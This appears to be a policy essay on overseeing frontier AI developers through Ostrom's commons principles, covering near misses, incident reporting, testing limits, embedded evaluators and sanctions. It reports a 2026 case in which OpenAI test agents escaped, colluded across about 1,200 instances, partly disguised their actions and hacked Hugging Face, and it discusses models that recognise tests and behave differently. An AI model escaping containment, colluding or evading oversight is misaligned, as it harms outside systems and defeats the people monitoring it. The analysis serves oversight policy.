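A near miss is an event that could have led to serious harm but did not. Near misses are more common than disasters, so they may help when evidence is scarce, but how much they help depends on what investigators find out about them.

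Suppose AI agents escape from their test environments 20 times a year. If each escape has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in catastrophe, the yearly risk is about 2%. If the chance is 1 in 20,000, the yearly risk is 0.1%. Someone who began by thinking these two risks equally likely, and then saw 200 escapes in ten years without a catastrophe, would favor the lower risk by only about 55 to 45. They would reach the same odds from the ten years without a catastrophe, even if they knew nothing about the escapes. Counting escapes shows how often agents get out, but not what would happen if the remaining safeguards failed.

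Now suppose investigators establish how far each escape got. Automatic monitoring caught 180 of the 200, staff stopped 18 of the remaining 20, and a final safeguard stopped the last two. One escape in 100 therefore reached the final safeguard. If that safeguard fails once in ten such cases, the total risk per escape is 1 in 1,000, and if it fails once in 200, the risk is 1 in 20,000. The disagreement is now about a single safeguard, which engineers can test directly hundreds of times.

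This works only if the near miss started down the same path a catastrophe would take. The 2026 hackings help show whether companies can contain their agents and how quickly they notice an escape, but they reveal little about whether a model could help a terrorist make a virus. The method also assumes that the safeguards would work the same way against a real catastrophe as against an ordinary escape. A more capable model might get past all of them with one trick, and a model that behaved well until nobody could stop it would produce no near misses.

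People can also read the same near miss in opposite ways. When no one is hurt, a company might say its safeguards worked, while a critic might say the company was lucky. The record has to show what stopped the event, because the company's reading is reasonable if a monitor caught an AI agent as its designers intended, but the critic is right if the agent happened to run out of computing time.

### Reporting incidents

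Most current laws do not require companies to report near misses. Sidhu and colleagues compared the definitions that laws and public databases use.

| Definition | Does an event count if nobody was harmed? |
|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Yes, if it nearly caused harm |
| AIAAIC Repository, another public database | Yes, if it became public and could have caused harm |
| OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries | No |
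| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | No |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, "critical safety incident" | Only if a model deceives its developer to evade controls and so materially increases catastrophic risk |

The exception in the last row does not apply to deception in a test designed to provoke it. Loss of control over a model otherwise counts only if it causes death or injury, so an agent could break into another company's computers without triggering a report. CalMatters notes that advocates of stricter rules want a lower threshold for this reason. In a September order, Newsom sought recommendations on adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents", and the November proposals would expand reporting.

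Few governments have a working system for learning from AI incidents and near misses. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries, using public information up to August 2026, and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses, although mature high-risk industries track theirs. Companies' own logs will not fill the gap, because automatic monitors miss many incidents. In research on generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people reported 38.3% of the incidents.

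Ezell and colleagues observe that developers also have poor incentives to share some of their findings. A detailed report of a mistake can help a competitor avoid it, and it can help an injured customer sue. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes how American aviation handles a similar problem by giving limited immunity from enforcement to people who voluntarily report safety issues. This lets some careless conduct go unpunished. For AI, a law could limit that effect by protecting prompt reports of near misses but not attempts to conceal actual harm.

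An incident report is useful only if somebody learns from it and changes something. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites evidence that only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to visible responses or corrective action. Some companies may have fixed the problem without announcing it, but then other developers could not copy the fix. According to the Los Angeles Times, California plans to publish yearly summaries from 2027 that will combine incidents and remove the names. If a summary gave only a total, such as twelve incidents, another developer could not tell which safeguard to fix.

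To learn from an incident, investigators need to reconstruct its causes. Sidhu and colleagues describe a method by Ezell and colleagues for examining the system itself, its surroundings and the agent's errors. If an agent escaped from a test, for instance, training might have rewarded it for high scores by any means, an engineer might have left an internet connection open, and the agent might have misread the limits of its task. Each cause needs a different repair. Investigators also need the developer to have kept logs of what the agent did. Nuclear operators already exchange incident reports, and AI developers could do the same without waiting for the public summaries. UA.News reports that under California's November proposals, the state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate after every emergency shutdown, identify lessons and update its safety guidance.

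### Smaller failures and forecasts

Smaller disasters can teach people about larger ones if both work in the same way, but it is often hard to tell whether they do. Noy and Uher (2022) discuss solar storms in *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* In 1989, a storm cut off electricity to more than 6 million people in Quebec for about nine hours. The storm of 1859 was roughly three times as powerful, but there was no modern grid for it to damage. One estimate is that a similar storm today could leave about 130 million Americans without power for months or years by destroying large transformers. Other researchers think the grid would shut down before much equipment was damaged and that power would soon return, and the Quebec blackout did not settle which view is right.

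The size of past losses can mislead too. In *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser explain that catastrophes tend to have "fat-tailed" distributions, in which a few extreme events can be far larger than all the others. If each tenfold increase in size makes a loss a hundred times rarer, small losses make up most of the expected damage, but if it makes a loss only five times rarer, the largest losses do. A long list of minor AI incidents cannot show which pattern holds for events much larger than any on the list.

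Forecasting has a similar limit. Sidhu and colleagues report that aviation, epidemiology and cybersecurity already use past incidents to predict future ones, but that little such work exists for AI. These methods can estimate how often a familiar failure will recur, but they have no past cases from which to predict the first failure of a new kind. Even where some records exist, experts can disagree widely. Researchers usually describe a solar storm like the one in 1859 as a once-in-a-century event, but Noy and Uher cite a study by Moriña and colleagues that put the chance at 0.46% to 1.88% per decade, roughly five to twenty times lower.

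Nobody can check a forecast of AI catastrophe in time to use the result. But forecasters can predict other events that will happen soon and often. Before each new model is ready, its developer could record which dangerous tasks it expects the model to complete and whether it expects the model to break out of a particular test environment. An outside tester could then compare these predictions with the results. A developer that often underestimates its models in these predictions has a weak claim to decide for itself where catastrophic danger begins.

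## Monitoring when capabilities can be hidden

Ostrom's fourth principle, the best supported in Cox and colleagues' review, is that the people who monitor a commons are users or answer to the users. It is not obvious why anyone monitors, since monitoring takes time and each member would benefit even if somebody else did it.

Irrigators who take turns drawing water can watch each other without special effort. Suppose one farmer has the canal until noon, when the next farmer's turn starts. If the first keeps his gate open an extra half hour, the second loses water worth 6. If there is a one in three chance of this when nobody is looking, being at the canal at noon saves the second farmer 2 on average. This takes him almost no extra effort, because he has to come anyway to open his own gate. The first farmer stays until noon to get his full turn, so he can stop the second from starting early.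 Ostrom pointed out that a rotation brings together the two people most concerned about cheating, just when either could cheat.

This arrangement works only if breaches are visible, watching is worth the watcher's effort, and the watcher is independent of the person watched. An open gate is easy to see. The second farmer isn't neutral, but he wants the gate shut, so he won't overlook a breach as a favour. A hired guard has less at stake, so the users have to give him a reason to watch carefully, as the Spanish irrigators did.

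Frontier AI lacks these conditions by default. If a company skips a safety test, its rivals lose nothing immediately and probably never find out. They might gain from exposing the company, because some of its customers would switch to them, but they can't observe its internal work. Members of the public can observe even less, although they have more to lose.

### What outsiders can see

| Part of AI development | What outsiders can see | Ways to check it |
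|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | A good deal, because few factories make the chips and large sites need a lot of power | Sales records, satellite images, compute accounting |
| Public releases | Whatever a customer can see | Tests by anyone with access |
| Capabilities before release | Only what the developer reports or lets others test | The developer's own tests, government institutes, outside evaluators |
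| Use of models inside the company | Very little | Evaluators on the premises, logs, whistleblowers |
| Security | Little, until somebody breaks in or out | Audits, trial attacks by hired experts |
| Training choices | Very little | Training records, interviews with staff |

Compute accounting estimates how many operations a developer used from the number of chips, their speed and the time they ran. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second for 100 days perform about 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> in total, just under California's threshold. An inspector who can count the chips can work out the largest training run a developer could have carried out, but learns much less about what the resulting model can do, as the comparison of Kimi K2.5 with Grok 4 showed.

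Learning what an unreleased model can do requires testing it, and the developer decides who can run the tests. OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, that it had worked with the American and British government institutes and with private evaluators. The private evaluators included METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models, and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers.

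Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes the limits of testing a model shortly before its release. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and some of the worst losses of control could happen during that time. Much also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model and what staff do after an alarm. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), evaluators therefore assessed whole companies. Each participating company gave them access to its most capable internal models and to private information about how it used and monitored AI, and decided which of that information METR could publish.

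Employees often know when a colleague has skipped a test, so whistleblowers can reveal what no outside test would find. California's SB 53 forbids developers to punish safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. But employees' incentives are nearly the opposite of those of the waiting farmer, who loses water if he keeps quiet. An employee usually loses nothing by keeping quiet and may lose a job, or a career in a small industry, by speaking up, so nobody can count on a whistleblower coming forward.

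### What a thousand clean tests show

Even a tester with full access faces a statistical limit. Suppose a model does something dangerous in a fraction *p* of its uses. The chance that *n* independent trials all go well is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If that chance is below 5%, the clean record is hard to reconcile with *p*. The 95% upper bound is therefore the value of *p* that solves

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

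For small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but a thousand clean trials aren't enough to distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails 3,000 times in a million uses. That level of assurance may be good enough when a failure means a rude answer, but it is weak when one failure could help somebody spread a disease.

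The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, but a thousand rewordings of one question are closer to one trial than to a thousand. And the tests have to resemble real use, which is harder to guarantee because models may recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo Research names this as a further limit of outside testing. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) summarises its earlier work with OpenAI, which found that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how models behave.

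Suppose a model recognises a fraction *r* of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other *n*(1 − *r*) trials carry any information, so the bound becomes 3 / [*n*(1 − *r*)]. If the model recognises nine tests in ten, a thousand clean trials give only as much information as a hundred trials it doesn't recognise, and the bound rises from 0.3% to 3%. If it recognises all of them, the tests provide no evidence about how it behaves elsewhere, and running more of the same kind would not help. Testers seldom know *r*. They can make the tests more realistic or study records of real use, but they need the developer's permission to study those records.

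Showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability is harder still. One success proves that the model can do something, but a hundred failures may only mean that the testers gave it poor instructions or tools. OpenAI therefore runs some cybersecurity tests with certain safeguards switched off to measure the model's full ability. Such a test can itself be dangerous if the model escapes the test environment.

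### Measuring the strongest models

Some of the best-known tests have also become too easy. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview already had an estimated time horizon of at least 16 hours, and developers have released stronger models since.

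When a model solves nearly every task in a test, the estimate depends on the few hardest ones. If only five tasks were longer than 16 hours, for instance, one more success would raise the success rate on them by 20 percentage points. METR could then be confident that a model had passed the 16-hour mark without knowing by how much.

Longer tasks would solve the problem, but they are expensive. Confirming that a task takes a person 160 hours means paying a skilled person for about four working weeks, then repeating this for enough other tasks to make the result reliable. METR's warning concerns one set of tasks, and government institutes can still compare how well models carry out cyberattacks. But if a developer's safety framework sets a limit above what the available tests can measure, nobody can check whether a model has crossed it.

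### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. AI agents running on those models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The table draws on OpenAI's technical report and on Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed and did |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team inside OpenAI sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and instances of forbidden internet access |
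| June 27 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert; the staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | OpenAI receives another alert and takes the affected service offline; cyber tests resume on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | The agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| July 17 | OpenAI, a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether its own data is affected |
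| July 19–20 | After a new alert, OpenAI compares evidence with Hugging Face and finds the link |
| July 21 | OpenAI makes its part in the incident public |

Like the farmer whose water goes missing, Hugging Face had good reason to watch its own systems, and its automatic monitoring caught the intrusion. But it could see only its own end of the attack, and it did not know which model was behind the break-in when it announced it. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then used Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own machines.

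OpenAI had much better evidence but took longer to understand it. Nearly eight weeks passed between the internal team's observation in May and the day the company made the link, although not all of the early activity led to the break-in. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise in early July how significant the agents' messages to one another were, and it acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Recording a breach is of little use until the record reaches someone who understands it and has the authority to stop the test.

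An outside evaluator testing models before release would probably have missed the danger, because the model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI then let outsiders investigate. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had planned on two days but invited them back twice to settle questions about the data and give them a fuller set of records.

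They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The test runs therefore lacked the independence that the 3/*n* rule requires. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had also disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its monitors ultimately see.

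Unlike monitoring an irrigation canal, this investigation was expensive. It used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied for free. The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

METR took no payment, but OpenAI controlled much of the inquiry. OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine, and it could remove any non-public information from their report except a general description of the terms. METR was allowed to say whether the redactions mattered, and it said that none did except where it had noted them. The inquiry did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned repairs, so the report did not independently check how the company had handled its alerts.

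METR also admitted to a non-financial conflict of interest. It wanted companies to keep inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and wrote that this had affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. The admission is to METR's credit, but it shows a pressure that a farmer waiting for his turn at the canal doesn't face, because he doesn't need to be invited back.

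According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR has since said that a thorough investigation would require the ability to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

A state can demand information that invited outsiders can only request. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports his claim that the company had made 27 loss-of-control incidents public but told investigators of more than 80. If he is right, the public knew of about a third, though some of the undisclosed incidents may have been minor. No court has tested the allegations. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory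 has identified.

The complaint also describes a later escape, on September 20. OpenAI allegedly detected it within minutes, much faster than in July, but the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. That delay matters because monitoring protects people only if someone acts on the alarm.

### Evaluators inside the companies

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

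Anthropic's arrangement with METR and OpenAI's with Apollo Research have different terms. The details come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), and documents that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

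| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Office space, company hardware and roughly the same systems as Anthropic's risk assessors | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No internal Slack (the staff messaging system); OpenAI must be told before serious talks with staff it has not approved |
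| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Both arrangements clearly improve on six days at OpenAI's offices after an attack. The evaluators can examine training and internal use as well as finished models, and can explain publicly what limited their work. Four months also gives them time to notice a pattern they would miss in a short visit.

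The restrictions on talking to employees are harder to defend. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that staff help evaluators find their blind spots. Evaluators most need to hear from employees with concerns, who may be especially unwilling to speak if the company knows about the conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

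OpenAI responds that no standards exist yet for such work, that evaluators may ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher OpenAI had dismissed, said the company was quietly retreating from Altman's promise. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators after the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but agrees that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

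The label "embedded evaluator" also covers quite different jobs. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, with conclusions for both the public and OpenAI. Goodfire will help to monitor and debug training runs, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the main audience for this work is OpenAI's researchers. The work may make the models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to inspection. At Anthropic, SecureBio is checking the chemical and biological part of a risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

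Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test a developer's specific safety claims. For example, a company might claim that its monitors would detect a model working against its instructions, and the evaluators would look for cases that the monitors miss. This gives the public a definite statement to judge, provided the developer doesn't choose only the claims it expects to pass. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings don't influence decisions.

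### Who appoints and pays the monitors

Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. Yet Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for an evaluation, and the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Accenture may do honest work, but it could lose much more than one evaluation contract if it angered Anthropic.

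The choice of evaluator matters even when the evaluator is unpaid. Suppose five organisations could audit a developer, and their chances of reporting a certain fault are 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50%. Choosing the auditor at random gives a 70% chance of a report, but the chance falls to 50% if the developer picks the most lenient one. OpenAI and Anthropic do not seem to have picked evaluators for leniency, since both let METR in after its report on the Hugging Face attack. But a company under more pressure could do so, and a voluntary arrangement would not stop it.

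Illinois's SB 315 legally requires large developers to undergo audits. This is stronger than the September pledges or the White House accord because a company can't simply cancel a required audit when it expects a bad result. But the requirement doesn't by itself make the auditor independent. An auditor still has a reason to be lenient if the developer selects it, pays it and decides whether to rehire it the next year. California's November proposal for licensed verifiers would let the state exclude bad ones, but licensing alone would not stop a developer from choosing the most lenient firm on the list.

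In the villages Ostrom studied, users could safely appoint the guards because the users themselves suffered when a guard ignored violations. An evaluator who answers only to an AI developer is not accountable to most of the people at risk. Developers could inspect one another, as nuclear operators do, but they would expose their trade secrets to competitors.

A law could instead require developers to pay into a common fund and let a public body assign the auditors. If the rate were 0.1% of revenue, a company earning $500 million would contribute $500,000 a year, little more than the computing credits METR used in its investigation, while one earning $20 billion would contribute $20 million. The public body would need enough expertise to judge the auditors' work and enough independence from the industry to use that expertise. It could draw the auditors by lot, as the fishers of Alanya do with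 their starting places, so that an auditor would not lose its next assignment for writing a harsh report.

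## Graduated sanctions and the settling of disputes

The farmers around Valencia in Spain have their own water court. Those on each main canal elect a fellow farmer, called a syndic, to run it. Every Thursday the syndics meet outside the Apostles' Door of Valencia's cathedral to hear complaints. The parties speak for themselves in public, without lawyers. The syndic of the canal concerned stands aside while the others decide the case on the spot. Any fine follows that canal's own rules.

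The court applies Ostrom's fifth and sixth principles, which cover graduated penalties and the settling of disputes. Ostrom found that initial penalties in long-lasting commons were surprisingly low, yet few farmers seem to have cheated. Using medieval records of fines in the Valencia region, she estimated that there were about 200 recorded offences for 25,000 opportunities to steal water, a rate of 0.8%. The true rate was probably higher, since guards don't catch everyone.

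### How a small penalty works

Small fines rarely make cheating unprofitable. Suppose half an hour of stolen water is worth 6, the fine is 2, and the guard catches half the thieves. The expected fine is 1, so a farmer who cared only about money would steal whenever he could. If such fines help, they must do so in some way other than making theft unprofitable.

Graduated sanctions work partly by correcting mistakes. A farmer may misread the time or not know that a rule has changed, and a small fine alerts him to the error without ruining him. The fine also shows his neighbours that the guard is watching, which matters to people who keep the rules only as long as others do. The offender stays in the group too, where he keeps paying his dues and cleaning the canal. If he lost his water permanently after one offence, he would have no further reason to respect anyone else's turn.

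Starting with small penalties also protects honest members. Suppose a careful farmer accidentally breaks a rule in 2% of seasons and is always caught. A cheat breaks one every season, and the guard catches him half the time. If the first detected offence meant expulsion, the careful farmer would have an 18% chance of losing his water within ten seasons (1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>). If expulsion came only at the third, his chance would be below 0.1%, while the cheat's would still be about 95%.

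### Experiments with fines

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested fines and discussion in the laboratory. Eight players each received 25 tokens a round and divided them between two markets. The first paid a safe 5 cents a token. The second was the commons. If the group invested *X* tokens there, it earned 23*X* − 0.25*X*² cents in total, which the players shared in proportion to what each had invested there.

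Investing *X* tokens in the commons therefore earned the group 18*X* − 0.25*X*² cents more than investing them in the safe market. The gain is greatest at 36 tokens, where it is 324 cents. But each player has a reason to keep investing until the group reaches 64 tokens, where the gain is only 128 cents, or 40% of the maximum. In some versions of the game, players could talk once or repeatedly, and in some they could pay a fee to fine another player.

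| What the players could do | Share of the possible gain | Share left after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | – |
| Fine, but not talk | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once | 55% | – |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | – |
| Talk once, with fines that the experimenters imposed | 85% | 67% |
| Talk once, with fines that the group chose to have | 93% | 90% |

Fines without discussion left the players worse off than no fines, because they spent so much on punishing one another. Players who talked and then chose to have fines hardly needed to use them. But only a few groups made that choice, and they may have been more cooperative to begin with.

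These fines did not rise with repeated offences. Van Klingeren and Buskens (2023), in *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation*, found that graduated penalties worked better than strict ones in the long term in a similar game. They found only partial evidence that penalties work better when the players choose them. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) found that groups tended to fall into wasteful retaliation if their largest contributors punished too readily. When those contributors punished more patiently, even groups that began badly did well.

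Computer simulations give some further support. In *Evolving Sustainable Institutions in Agent-Based Simulations with Learning* (Zosh, Pape and colleagues, 2024), simulated users learned how to behave under different penalties, and a simulated planner searching for the best policy arrived at graduated ones. But all these results come from games in which a group can survive a bad round and play the next.

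### When the first breach may be the last

In the canal example, the guard needs six seasons on average to catch the cheat three times, and a canal can survive six thefts. But if each breach carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, six of them would carry a risk of about 6%, which is a lot to accept for the sake of patience with one developer. A penalty after the catastrophe would come too late for most of the victims, and the threat of one would do little beforehand because of the underdeterrence Wiener describes.

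Regulators could apply graduated sanctions to breaches of procedure long before any harm occurs, such as when a developer skips a required test, reports an incident late or switches off a monitor during a training run. These breaches are more frequent than disasters and usually leave records. Suppose each developer has 50 such duties a year. One that neglects a tenth of them commits five breaches a year, while one that neglects a hundredth commits one every two years. A regulator that saw the breaches could tell the two apart fairly soon and raise penalties while there was still time to change the careless developer's behaviour.

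One such accusation came in September 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including some on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the group is right, a low penalty suits the breach, because a missing document injures nobody and the company can still write it.

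Following procedure does not guarantee safety, though, because a developer can complete every required test and still misjudge the results. A regulator that judges companies by the amount of paperwork they file may reward the one with the most administrative staff. Penalties for late reports can also discourage companies from reporting at all, unless those that come forward promptly get some protection. Laws such as SB 53, which penalise a company for breaking its own safety framework, give it a reason to write a vague one.

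### A ladder of sanctions

The table below illustrates the principle with a sketch of how penalties for frontier developers could rise. Some of the steps would need new laws.

| Step | Example of a breach | Who could apply it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Private warning with a deadline | An incident report arrives two days late | An outside auditor or a regulator |
| 2. Public notice | The developer misses the new deadline or skips a test | A regulator, or an evaluator free to publish |
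| 3. Extra inspections at the developer's expense | It skips tests repeatedly | A public body that assigns auditors |
| 4. Fines that rise with each offence | It conceals an incident or lies about a test | The European Commission, or a state attorney general through a court |
| 5. Limits on releasing or using a model | It runs a dangerous model without the required safeguards | The European Commission within the EU, or an American court |
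| 6. A halt on large training runs | It ignores the limits or turns inspectors away | A court, or a licensing body if a legislature created one |

A developer's first penalty would not always be the mildest sanction. Someone in Shiwa who broke open a dike during a drought could hardly expect a friendly word, and a developer that hid a model's escape should likewise not get a private warning.

The deadlines at each step would also have to be set in days rather than months, at least for anything that affects a model still in training. If each of the first five steps gave the developer 30 days to respond, a halt would come after 150 days, by which time a 100-day training run would be over.

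Halting a training run as a precaution is different from halting it as a punishment. In Valencia, an irrigation guard can close an open gate on Monday and leave the fine to Thursday's court. A regulator could stop a training run as soon as a monitor failed, let it resume once the company had repaired the monitor, and decide later whether anyone deserved a penalty. Without that separation, the person who sees the alarm may hesitate to stop the run, because doing so would mean accusing the company of wrongdoing.

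### What the laws provide

The main laws on frontier AI differ enormously in what they can cost a company.

| Law | Maximum fine | What it punishes | How it rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Intentional or negligent breaches of the duties on general-purpose models, including refusal to give information or access | With the nature, gravity and duration of the breach |
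| California's SB 53, as passed in 2025 | $1 million per violation | Missing documents, unreported incidents, false statements, failure to follow the company's own framework | With severity |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | $1 million, then $3 million | Breaches of the duties to publish and report | After the first violation |

Of the three laws, only New York's sets a higher maximum fine for repeat offenders, but that maximum of $3 million is still very little for a large developer. The European maximum is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it grows with a large company but can weigh more heavily on a small one. Z.ai, for example, could be fined €15 million, which is far more than 3% of its turnover.

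The audits that Illinois's SB 315 requires could uncover a breach before anyone is hurt. The EU has a further advantage because the Commission can, besides fining a developer, open a "structured dialogue" with it, accept binding commitments, and require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers come close to graduated sanctions, although they govern what a company sells in the EU better than what it trains elsewhere.

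*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California's bill became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state in August to toughen it.

### Would a fine deter a large developer?

Suppose a developer with a yearly turnover of $47 billion considers skipping a safety test that would delay a new model by a month. The largest fine under Article 101 would be 3% of $47 billion, or $1.41 billion. If the chance of detection is 20% and detection always leads to the maximum fine, the expected fine is

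0.2 × $1.41 billion = $282 million.

Revenue of $47 billion a year is about $3.9 billion a month. If all of that revenue depended on the new model, a month's delay would defer almost fourteen times the expected fine. On the same assumptions, the American penalties are negligible.

| Maximum fine | Expected fine at a 20% chance of detection | Time the developer takes to earn the expected fine |
|---|---|---|
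| EU: $1.41 billion | $282 million | 2.2 days |
| New York, repeat violation: $3 million | $600,000 | 7 minutes |
| California: $1 million | $200,000 | 2 minutes |

This comparison overstates how attractive skipping the test usually is. The developer keeps selling its old models during the delay, so it loses only the extra sales the new one would have brought. If the new model would raise sales by 10%, a month's delay would cost the developer $392 million, still more than the expected fine. If it would raise them by 5%, the delay would cost $196 million, and the fine would be enough to deter the developer from skipping the test. The loss equals the expected fine when the increase is about 7%.

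The $3.9 billion is revenue, not profit, and customers who have to wait a month may still buy. If all of them did, the developer would lose only the use of the money for a month, which is worth about $33 million at 10% interest. But sales that go to a competitor may never come back, so the European fine deters least when a race is close.

The calculation also leaves out lawsuits, lost trust and employees who resign. A regulator can raise the expected fine by increasing either the fine or the chance of detection. Better detection also lets the other developers see whether the rules are working. But a fine large enough to threaten a company's survival gives the company a strong reason to hide the breach, and a court may hesitate to impose such a fine.

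### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred name for AI. The accord describes four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
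2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The layered design makes sense because each layer checks the one before it. If engineers overlook an alarm, the internal team may notice, and if managers ignore that team, the auditor can tell the board. But the last layer is still part of the company. Business Standard notes that the accord sets up no common auditor or testing method, so one company's audit may be much easier than another's. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* adds that the companies need not publish the results, so a customer or competitor may never learn that a company has failed its audit.

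The accord has no graduated sanctions, since nothing happens to a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding". Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden, called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

The accord's wording is also weak. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* carries a critique by a former official who negotiated security agreements with companies for CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States. By law, those agreements had to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The accord mostly sets out what the signers "believe" each company "should" do, and the critic found the word "will" only in their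 promise to meet regularly about standards. But The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a firmer sentence from the accord: "each of our companies are committed to doing this".

That sentence may matter if the FTC tries to enforce the companies' commitments under the accord. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy association IAPP, thinks the FTC can do so through its power to act against businesses that deceive consumers. To count as deceptive, a statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably and be material to the consumer's decision, according to Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy*.

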